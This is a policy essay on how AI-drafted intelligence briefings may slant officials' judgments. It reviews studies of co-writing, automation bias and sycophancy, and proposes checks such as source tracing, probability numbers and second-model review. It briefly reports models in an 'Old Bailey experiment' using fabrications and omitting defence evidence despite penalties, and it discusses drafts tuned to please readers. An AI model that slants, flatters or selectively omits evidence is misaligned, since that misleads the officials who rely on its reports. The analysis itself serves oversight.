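The best-known early experiment used a much weaker model than today's. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good in one group's sessions and that it was bad in the other's.

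People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the position it favoured as those who wrote alone. Using it also seems to have changed their views. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had worked with the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Laziness explains only part of the slant in participants' writing. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the slant also appeared in posts that took four to six minutes to write. Only 10% of writers noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it shared their view, compared with 30% when it contradicted them.

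A later study led by Cornell University covered more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, people's views moved towards the AI's position even when they used none of its text. Warning them about the bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. A slanted draft might still change a staff officer's view of the submarines, even if the officer rewrites every sentence.

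For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues replayed AI-assisted writing sessions to 19 people who had just finished them, asked them about each choice, and traced ideas through 1,291 other sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out their own ideas, so they spent their time judging and extending the AI's. If the AI raised a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for words the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

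An editor would struggle to catch this kind of influence because every sentence might be accurate. If a model opens the submarine draft with a paragraph about war preparations, the officer may spend twenty minutes improving that paragraph without ever asking what the satellite images show.

### Approving a finished draft

A staff officer is more likely to receive a whole draft than a stream of suggestions. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whole drafts with 1,501 British adults. Participants rated their opinions on political questions, listed their reasons and wrote a full paragraph. A model then used one of these three inputs to write a new paragraph, which the participants edited until it reflected their opinion.

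They changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. The AI versions made writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. In a briefing, an analyst's hesitant paragraph is a clue that she isn't sure. The AI version would remove that clue and make her sound much like a colleague with better evidence.

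These writers could spot a misstatement without any research because they knew their own opinions and had just written them down, whereas a staff officer has to compare the draft with a dozen reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a faulty one when doing so took extra effort.

Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but the writers did not edit more as a result. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect either. Software that generated several drafts and picked the one closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. An agency that chose its drafting tool by asking staff which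 one they liked could easily reject the more faithful one.

In June 2026, a contributor to the CIA's journal similarly warned that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that analysts short of time may accept them uncritically. The contributor also warned that AI can affect how an analyst frames a problem before there is any text to check. The contributor gave no measurements, but the warnings fit what Bhat and colleagues observed.

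Still, none of these writing experiments had participants check the draft against a file of evidence. Analysts do that for a living, and an error could damage their careers. The experiments are good evidence that people approve slanted text when they can compare it only with their own opinions, but weaker evidence about trained analysts who have the source reports in front of them. How well those analysts catch a slant probably depends on whether they have time to read the reports.

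### Automation bias and the aircraft test

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to follow it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest test in a security setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as wing and tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

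After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after an AI advised them. The table gives the estimated chance of switching.

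| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, while those who know a little become overconfident in it. A minister who uses a chatbot every day but has never learned how it works could be among the most overconfident. The researchers couldn't assign people a background in AI, though, so other traits of those who know a little may explain part of the pattern.

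More skilled people switched their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. Praising the adviser's testing increased switching, but for AI advisers this effect appeared mainly among people who already trusted AI more than average.

Switching to a well-tested adviser's answer could be sensible, because some of the advice was right and a key feature of the aircraft was completely hidden in the harder rounds. The curve therefore shows differences in how much people rely on AI more clearly than it shows who relies on it too much.

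Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the public by arguing that relatively junior military personnel, "rather than elites working in the White House", would identify aircraft. That is a fair defence of their design, but it also means the results don't directly show how a senior official reads a briefing.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

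The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

This is encouraging, and military training may well be part of the reason. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people learned a lot about AI's mistakes in between.

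Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials with AI advice, so the 229 rejections the researchers counted would be 89% of those cases. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so many of them had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to switch.

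Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true. But a general who hears that a drafting tool has passed extensive tests may also trust it more, even if the tests covered factual errors and not slant.

People can also defer to an AI about something they can see for themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with the AI also made their own judgments more biased.

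An official reading a briefing about submarines is in a worse position to catch a slant than either group. The cadets could look at the aircraft again, but she knows about the harbour only from the briefing.

### Why senior officials may be hard to persuade

An experienced official would probably resist a slanted draft better than any of these participants. She may have followed the region for thirty years and be able to supply the missing counterargument herself. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues on the tone of AI answers, people with firm opinions changed their views less than people with weak ones, and few survey participants have opinions as firm as a foreign minister's.

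A senior official also hears other accounts from ambassadors, allied governments, rival departments and journalists, some of whom would be glad to prove the briefing wrong. Over the years she has learned which briefer always expects war and which never admits doubt. If she sends a destroyer on bad information, she will take the blame in public, which gives her a far stronger reason to ask questions than a bonus gives someone taking a survey.

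Many officials may also distrust AI. More of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the young people in the public sample clearly tended to agree. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that an official who has barely used AI would be fairly cautious about it.

Fluent AI text does not always increase trust. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted strangers' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with help from an AI's recommendations. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change how much they relied on those recommendations. Similarly, in experiments on public-sector decisions about teachers, people whose other evidence contradicted a prediction were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

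An official would probably catch a slanted draft that contradicts her on a subject she knows well, if she has a day to think about it. A clumsy attempt to change her mind might even make her trust the agency less. It is less certain that she would catch the slant if the draft doesn't contradict her, the subject is less familiar, or she has less time.

### Where that resistance weakens

Firm opinions help an official notice slant in a draft that disagrees with her, but they help less when the draft agrees with her. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, writers were three times as likely to notice the assistant's slant when it contradicted them. In the experiments on teachers, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. If an agency trained its drafting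 tool on what the official approves, the drafts would tend to confirm her views, and she would be least suspicious where her views were strongest.

There is some evidence that AI does more than confirm what people already think. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. On average the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, though most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. A more flattering AI moved them away less. This is encouraging when the advice is informative, but it also means that AI can sway people who already have a leaning.

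Another weakness is that an official can use her other sources only if she has time to call them, and in a crisis the ambassador's line may be busy. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the test can't isolate the effect of haste.

A senior official's knowledge of her briefers mainly helps her spot people who don't believe what they are saying. She can ask a briefer whether he really thinks war is likely and watch his face. But if he has spent the morning editing a slanted draft, the writing experiments suggest that he may have come to believe it, in which case his answer would be sincere but wrong.

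Rival sources protect a senior official only if their errors differ. Röttger and colleagues tested models from three developers, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. No two of them significantly distorted the writers in opposite directions on any measure. Two departments using different models could therefore both send her drafts that sound too certain, and departments using the same model would be even more likely to make the same mistake.

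*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the study, 69 people made forecasts about a municipal task, saw advice from two AI sources, and could then revise their forecasts. They gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgment and the rest to the two sources.

Suppose an official does the same and splits the remaining weight equally. She initially puts the chance of war at 10%, and the full evidence supports 30%.

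| What the two sources tell her | Her final estimate |
|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | (10 + 30 + 30) / 3 ≈ 23% |
| 70% and 30% | (10 + 70 + 30) / 3 ≈ 37% |
| 70% and 70% | (10 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 50% |

One accurate source limits the error caused by a slanted one. When both sources share the slant, the official's estimate ends up 20 points too high, and she probably thinks that two departments have confirmed the warning. The experiment was small and had nothing to do with war, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

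If an agency knew that the official also consulted a chatbot that exaggerated the threat, it could understate the threat in its own briefing to compensate. The same experiment tested a simple version of this, in which one AI's advice offset the other's error. The final forecasts improved, but some error remained. Participants also differed in whether they consulted the second AI when doing so took an extra step. The agency's correction would be a form of impact tuning, and it would mislead the official on days when she hadn't consulted the chatbot.

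Distrust of AI protects an official only if she knows that AI wrote the draft, which depends partly on labelling. Distrust can also do harm, because an official who dismisses every AI draft will eventually dismiss an accurate warning. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

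### Keeping a human in the decision

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such a rule is valuable because it stops software from launching a strike by itself and leaves a person who has to answer for the decision. That person can also decide that even a 90% chance of being right isn't good enough to risk a war.

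But the rule only determines who decides. Suppose the official in the table will order the destroyer to sail if she puts the chance of war at 40% or more. She reaches 23% with two accurate sources and keeps the ship in port, but she reaches 50% with two slanted ones and sends it, although the full evidence supports only 30%. She makes the decision herself both times, so anyone checking for human involvement would find that the rule had worked.

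An official's power to say no protects only against errors she can detect independently. If CNN's sources are right about the Chinese ship, people were involved from the start, but the military still began preparing to intercept it. The operation stopped because officials looked into where the report had come from. If they had just reread the report and considered whether to approve the boarding, they might well have gone ahead.

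Organisations can also weaken the human check without removing the human. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated identification failed, contributing to three deaths. People operated the system, but by established practice they defaulted to its automated settings. The defaults that staff write into options papers could create a similar habit. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation, rather than individual bias, is responsible when it tells people in its procedures to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants.

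A stronger version of the rule would require the decision-maker to have access to some evidence that the drafting model didn't select. Compliance would be harder to verify than a signature, especially between two governments that won't show each other their intelligence.

### What the experiments leave untested

No serving minister, general or head of government read a slanted AI briefing in any of these experiments, so the results can't show how often such a reader would notice the slant, how far it would move their estimate, or whether years of working with the same briefer would help. The experiments also tested one reader at a time. In government, a staff officer who can check the draft reads it before an official who mostly can't, so it matters a great deal how much slant the staff officer leaves in.

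Kahn and colleagues suggest testing mid-career and late-career officers and running laboratory experiments with teams. In one such experiment, researchers could give staff officers a deliberately slanted draft and the full file of reports, then pass the officers' edited versions to retired senior officials. Recording everyone's estimates before and after reading would show who caught the slant and whether the officers who missed it had come to believe it.

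## Checks on the text of a briefing

Some checks work even if nobody notices that a draft is slanted. Staff can trace each claim to a source, add numbers to probability words, state outcomes as both gains and losses, keep a fixed place for dissent, label AI-written text, and have a second model compare the draft with its sources. American rules already require several of these, but that doesn't show that they work. The evidence on these checks comes from past intelligence failures, a study of British officials, and research on how analysts and the public read probability words.

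### What the American standards require

The September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate on Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand better analysis in a 2004 law, according to the National Intelligence University. The agencies' main answer was Intelligence Community Directive 203, now in force as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and informed by all available intelligence. Analysts must also meet nine standards of craft:

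- describe the quality of their sources
- explain uncertainty
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgments
- assess alternative explanations
- show why the subject matters to the reader
- argue clearly
- explain changes from earlier judgments
- judge accurately
- use visuals where they help

Under the accuracy standard, an official should receive the message the analyst meant to send. An AI edit that changes "may be preparing" to "is preparing" violates this standard even if the analyst approves the edit without noticing the change.

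Agencies must train analysts in the standards every year and evaluate their products against them. Analysts can also take complaints about bias to an ombuds. But an evaluation may come long after the official has acted. The directive also covers only intelligence analysis, so an options paper doesn't have to meet its standards.

### Tracing claims and counting sources

A staff officer traces a draft by looking for the passage in a report that supports each claim. This exposes invented evidence and judgments presented as facts, because no report contains either. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* helps by requiring analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever they cite a source or rely on one for a judgment.

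Counting sources takes more work. Three endnotes can lead to three reports that all repeat one agent, as happened with some claims about Iraq. The officer has to trace each report back to someone who saw or heard the information directly. She can't always do this, because agencies often hide a source's identity from their own analysts, and then she can only say that the claim has at least one source.

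Federal News Network reported that a December 2024 rule standardises how the agencies cite public and commercial information, including AI services. According to a guide by Pangea Research, analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed, and must name the original owner or creator of any material that a data provider has repackaged. Naming the original source should make it easier to see when two databases have copied the same post. Citing a chatbot shows how the analyst got a claim but gives no reason to believe it.

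Checking where the report on the Chinese ship came from exposed its error in time, but one episode doesn't show how many slanted drafts such checks would catch in ordinary work.

Tracing claims to their sources can't detect a slanted selection, because every report the draft cites is real. Endnotes also tend to disappear when an aide cuts a page to a paragraph, so the sentence itself should state the number of sources. Writing "one agent reported" instead of "sources confirm" adds little length.

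### Numbers beside the words

Directive 203 gives analysts a fixed list of probability terms, each with a range. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues) compares the American list with the one Britain's Defence Intelligence used in 2015.

| Term | American range | British range in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | Under 10% |
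| Very unlikely | 5–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | – |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Over 90% |

The lists gave different ranges for every term they shared. An American who read "unlikely" in a British paper could have mistaken a 15% chance for one as high as 45%.

Even within one country, the word alone can be too imprecise for the official's decision. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so an official who would approve boarding a ship only above 75% can't tell whether the estimate is high enough. With "likely (about 60%)", she can see that it isn't.

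Readers don't reliably use a list of definitions, even when they have it. Ho and colleagues analysed how people in Britain and Australia understood sentences from United Nations climate reports. Participants could consult the official definitions, yet only about a quarter of their estimates fell within the official ranges. Ranges based on how Americans had understood the same words captured 41% to 50%. In a second study, with professional intelligence analysts, lists made in a similar way also did better than the official ones. Neither study tested printing a number beside the word, but both suggest that a table of definitions at the back of a briefing won't be enough.

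Officials in an earlier experiment were also less supportive of a hostage raid when they saw its odds as percentages. But some readers struggle with numbers. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson had trouble with statistics as prime minister. Keeping the verbal estimate next to the percentage helps such readers.

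Directive 203 lets analysts state a confidence level to show how good their evidence is, which a percentage doesn't show. Analysts can't put the confidence level in the same sentence as a probability, because readers could confuse the two. According to the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently. A short reason, such as "because one agent is the only source", is clearer than "low confidence" alone.

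### Both halves of every outcome

For an options paper, checking the framing can be simple arithmetic. If 600 people are at risk, the numbers saved and lost in each outcome must add up to 600. The earlier evacuation paper would then describe the options like this:

- The convoy would save 200 people, and 400 would die.
- Waiting offers a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die.

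In DeKay's experiment with members of the public, framing had much less effect when the descriptions were complete, which supports this check. Each complete description still used only one kind of wording, such as "saved" and "not saved". Putting "save" and "die" in the same sentence might shrink the remaining effect.

None of the nine American standards mentions gains and losses, so staff would have to adopt this rule themselves. The rule also doesn't prevent other kinds of framing. The paper could still open with "Our objective is to bring all 600 home", omit a good option or set a default. Nor does the arithmetic help when the outcome can't be counted, such as lost credibility.

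### A fixed place for dissent

Directive 203 requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information and to bring serious disagreements between agencies to the reader's attention. It requires the main message to come first but doesn't specify where in the paper the contrary information and disagreements should go. The Iraq estimate shows why placement matters, since the Energy Department's dissent on the aluminium tubes was easy to miss.

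An agency could reserve two lines directly under the key judgment, one for the strongest evidence against it and one for any agency that disagrees. If no agency disagrees, the second line reads "none". An aide who cut either line to shorten the paper would then be removing something the official expects to see.

The dissenters on Iraq were closer to the truth, but dissenters are often wrong. A prominent objection can also make a 95% judgment look like an even chance, which is another reason to print the percentage.

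A drafter can still fill the lines reserved for dissent with a weak objection, or undercut a strong one, as the CIA did by calling the rocket explanation for the tubes a probable cover story. Letting the dissenting agency write its own lines would prevent this, but it wouldn't reveal a fact that every agency had overlooked.

### Labels and the rule on AI-only reports

The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set the clearest American rule on AI-written intelligence. It barred agencies from distributing reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless they warned readers of this. It also presumed that using AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis was "high impact". For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions,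 train its operators and guard against over-reliance. A chief AI officer could waive these steps for up to a year at a time.

The word "solely" left a large loophole, because an analyst who had rewritten one paragraph could argue that the report no longer came from AI alone. The framework also covered only AI within national security systems. It was apparently still in force in spring 2026, when the report on the Chinese ship circulated in the military. If that report carried a warning, it was not obvious enough for the first readers to act on. Nobody has established whether the rule applied to that chatbot.

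The framework probably no longer applies. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum behind the framework, along with "associated guidance". The new memorandum doesn't name the framework, but officials had written the framework to carry out the rescinded one. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a replacement policy, and none seems to be public. The memorandum itself requires AI to be reliable and controllable but contains no rule about warning readers. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing had replaced the framework, though it was concerned about civil liberties, not briefings.

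One sign that the framework survives is its listing on *SI Ethics*, a page on the intelligence agencies' website, under a title that replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The June memorandum still used "AI", so someone probably renamed the framework after it was rescinded. The agencies may still follow it, or someone may have replaced the term across the whole site. The memorandum's text is better evidence of the framework's status than a list of links.

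A separate labelling rule is more likely to survive. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for the intelligence agencies, requires them to tell recipients when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark. That wording is much broader than "solely". But agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, and the directive largely exempts unmodified AI that anyone can use free of charge, so a paragraph from a free chatbot might need no label. The directive's current force is uncertain because it builds on the rescinded framework and the June memorandum directed agencies to update their rules.

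A label disclosing AI use can correct a reader's false belief that an experienced analyst chose every word, but it can't show her which sentence is wrong. In the writing experiments described earlier, warning people that AI exaggerates did not make them edit more. Readers would also soon learn very little from a label that appeared on every paper. A useful label states what the AI did, because "AI translated two intercepts" and "AI wrote the key judgment" call for different amounts of checking.

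### How senior British officials responded to AI intelligence

The study by Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute is unusual because it involved senior officials. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned it to find out how analysts should present intelligence that relies on AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments responded to a threat to an election. Some of the intelligence in the exercise came from an invented AI system that sorted data into categories.

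The officials questioned this intelligence much more than they normally question other sources. They were willing to let it trigger an investigation, but not to take high-stakes action on it alone. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret.

The participants knew very different amounts about AI. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

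Participants generally thought that most final papers need only a label saying that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for accounting for its errors. Minor uses might not need a label at all. One concern was that details about a tool could lead officials to give it too much weight and ignore other sources.

Hughes and colleagues recommended that the government adopt standard wording for AI's limitations and guidance on when to disclose its use. They also proposed training for officials, a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems, and short, optional expert briefings just before major decisions. The study can't show whether the government adopted these recommendations.

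The exercise is good evidence that senior officials can become wary when they know AI is involved, but much weaker evidence that labels help them judge correctly. No comparison group saw the same intelligence without the AI, so the officials might have rejected sound intelligence just as readily as unsound. They also knew researchers were watching, and the invented system sorted data instead of writing text. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar, so the wariness of early 2024 may already have faded.

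### A second model as checker

A second model can do much of the tracing in minutes. Staff give it the draft and the source file in a new session, and ask it to find the source passage for each sentence, compare the level of certainty expressed in each, and list important reports that the draft doesn't use. This could catch invented claims, omitted doubts and some missing reports.

American intelligence has shown interest in such tools. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an essay on forecasting failures, describes an initiative called REASON as a fact-checker for analysts' drafts, but the description includes no measure of its accuracy. Some officials whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed suggested using AI to challenge assessments, including those of other models. There is more evidence from outside government. In the British persuasion experiments, for example, an AI checker's accuracy scores largely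 agreed with those of professional fact-checkers.

False alarms could make even a good checker tiresome. Suppose a draft contains 40 claims, two of them false, and the checker flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. On average it flags

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 false claims

38 × 0.1 = 3.8 true claims

About two-thirds of the checker's warnings are therefore mistaken, and a tired staff officer may start to dismiss them all. The checker may also share the drafting model's biases, since models from different developers tended to distort people's opinions in the same direction. Detecting a fault helps only if someone removes it. In the Old Bailey experiment, models that had learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly still used them.

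### Correcting a three-sentence briefing

Suppose a model writes this briefing about the two submarines:

> The foreign navy is preparing for war. Multiple sources confirm that it has cancelled leave for its submarine crews. A surprise attack would sink two of the fleet's ten ships.

The staff apply each check in turn.

| Check | What the staff find | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and count | A partner service and a newspaper only repeated one agent, who mentioned two crews | "One agent" and "two crews" |
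| Probability | No report states that war is coming, and the analyst's estimate is 45% | The number, its matching term and the reason for low confidence |
| Gains and losses | The losses come from a war game in which eight ships survived | The eight ships and the war game |
| Dissent | Images show no torpedoes going aboard, but the Defense Intelligence Agency puts the chance of war at 60% | Both points, under the key judgment |
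| Label | A model wrote the draft | The model's task and the analyst's |
| Second model | The agent heard about the leave from a colleague | "Heard" instead of "confirm" |

The corrected text reads:

> There is a roughly even chance (about 45%) that the foreign navy is preparing for war rather than an exercise. The strongest evidence against war is that satellite images show no torpedoes going aboard. The Defense Intelligence Agency puts the chance of war at 60%. Our confidence is low because only one agent has reported that leave has been cancelled. The agent heard from a colleague that the cancellation affects two crews. In a war game, a surprise attack sank two of the fleet's ten ships and left eight afloat. A model wrote the first draft, and an analyst checked it against the cited reports.

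Every sentence is now accurate, but the official could still make the wrong decision. This navy also cancelled leave for submarine crews before each of its last three autumn exercises. The drafting tool had retrieved only the past month's reports, so the analyst never saw that record. Suppose it should halve the odds of war. The odds fall from 45/55, or 0.82, to 0.41, and the probability becomes

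0.41 / (1 + 0.41) ≈ 29%.

If the official would send a destroyer when her estimate is 40% or more, she sends it after reading the corrected briefing, but she would have kept it in port if she had also known the missing fact.

The second model had nothing to flag because it had the same month of reports. Hughes and colleagues warn of this problem, comparing narrowly tuned AI to someone who keeps searching one haystack and ignores the rest of the field. If the record had been in the file, a list of unused reports might have revealed it. Other facts never reach any file, such as the agent's request for more money, which only her handler knows about. Finding them takes people who look beyond the draft, such as a red team. The corrections could make the omission more harmful, because a page with percentages, a source count and a dissent looks thoroughly checked.

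### Caveats in a crisis

Staff may object that a minister with ten minutes will skip the caveats, and that a crisis team has no time to write them. One participant in the Turing study said a report has "gone wrong" if reading it takes any skill or interpretation.

That is a strong argument against general caveats. "Sources may be unreliable" is true of nearly every briefing, so readers learn nothing from it. A specific caveat can replace words already there, as "one agent" replaces "multiple sources". The corrected example is about 100 words long, up from 30, but an official can still read it in about half a minute. The National War College survey found that short caveats can also affect decisions, although the officials were considering invented cases, not managing a crisis.

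Finding time to check the draft is harder. Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saved. Staff who can't check everything can start with the sentence that would trigger action, which in the ship report was the identification of the cargo. Directive 203 allows for this, since it lets agencies adapt the standards to the time available.

Some officials may take a label too seriously, like the participant who felt unable to decide. Hughes and colleagues suggest a plain main text for everyone, with technical details available on request. In a crisis, the label could also name the analyst who checked the draft, so the official has someone to call.

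## Checks on how briefings are commissioned, challenged and rated

Editing rules apply only to the draft that reaches the editor. If an agency rewards drafts for pleasing officials, its staff and software will tend to produce slants that the rules don't cover. In the Old Bailey experiment, for example, the model could still omit a witness who helped the defence, despite a penalty for false claims. An agency can also change what it rewards and have someone argue against the draft. The evidence on these checks comes from the history of American intelligence and from experiments with employees, members of the public and other volunteers. None of these experiments tested senior officials with AI-drafted briefings.

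### What agencies reward

If a ministry decides whether to renew a software contract based on a user satisfaction survey, the vendor has a reason to train its model to produce drafts that users approve of, even though the ministry hasn't asked for slanted text.

Counting how often officials accept a planning office's recommendations has the same fault. The office can raise the count by recommending better options or by leaving good alternatives off the list, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

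Agencies still need to know whether officials can use their papers. They could ask an official to state the main judgment, its probability and the best reason to doubt it, instead of asking whether she liked the paper.

### Scoring drafts against events

The Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, rewards honesty in a way that belief shift doesn't. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of war is 30%. If she writes q in the briefing, her expected score is

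0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q².

Writing 30% gives 0.21, the best score she can expect. Writing 70% gives 0.37, which is much worse, though it would probably alarm the official more.

This kind of scoring is practical for public questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models, all now old, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Lower scores are better, and the best model scored 0.161, while the site's human forecasters together scored 0.084. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, and when Spiro removed the 27% of questions that looked suspicious, the best model's score worsened to 0.212. An agency could run a similar test before buying a drafting tool, using only events after the model's training ended.

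Classified briefings are harder to score. Some judgments never resolve, and the people cleared to score them may work for the people who wrote them. The numbers are also small. Say a tool writes "80%" for judgments that come true 65% of the time. In a sample of n judgments, the share that come true varies by chance by about

√(0.65 × 0.35 / n),

or 15 points with ten judgments and 7.5 points with forty. A 15-point fault is therefore hard to tell from bad luck after ten judgments and becomes fairly clear only after about forty. If only one judgment in four ever resolves, the agency needs 160 of them, and by then it may well have replaced the model.

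A good warning can also be scored as a false alarm because officials acted on it and prevented the event. For example, a briefing might put the chance of war at 70%, after which the official sends a destroyer and the foreign navy goes home. Scoring smaller claims as well, such as whether submarines will leave port by Friday, reduces this problem and gives faster results. Someone other than the drafter should choose those claims, because a drafter could choose easy ones.

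An agency can audit briefings for omissions before the outcomes are known. It picks finished briefings at random and gives the full file for each to an analyst, who may also search outside it. She writes down her own estimate before reading the briefing. In the earlier submarine example, the corrected briefing put the chance of war at 45%, but an auditor who found the record of past autumn exercises would put it at about 29%. A single gap of 16 points might be the auditor's mistake, but if most of fifty audits find the briefing more alarming than the auditor's estimate, the process is probably biased towards alarm.

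RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to learn whether structured techniques, which are set procedures for testing a judgment, improve analysis. It proposed regular in-depth reviews and controlled experiments. RAND also reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications and found that those using the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, though this may be because more careful analysts are more likely to use them.

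### Multiple advocacy

The best-known plan for organised disagreement among a president's advisers is multiple advocacy. The political scientist Alexander George proposed turning the rivalry between departments into a managed debate in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He required that advocates cover the full range of serious options, that the president make up for differences in their resources, and that someone catch faults in the process before they affect the decision.

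George gave the job of managing the debate to the president's national security adviser, whom he called its custodian. He argued that the custodian should not also recommend policy, defend existing policy in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. An adviser who favors one option, such as sending a destroyer, is badly placed to ensure a fair hearing for another, such as calling in the ambassador.

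In the submarine case, the State Department might argue for the ambassador and the Navy for the destroyer. The custodian would have to find someone to argue for saying nothing, since no department gains much from that. Every options paper would then be open advocacy, so the advocates would also need a shared briefing written by someone else.

AI could make the advocates' resources more equal, because a small bureau with a good model can write as polished a paper as the Pentagon, but it could also widen the gap. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It warns that the best-funded departments would probably build the best systems and gain influence over decisions. A custodian would therefore have to compare the departments'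 models and their access to intelligence as well as their arguments.

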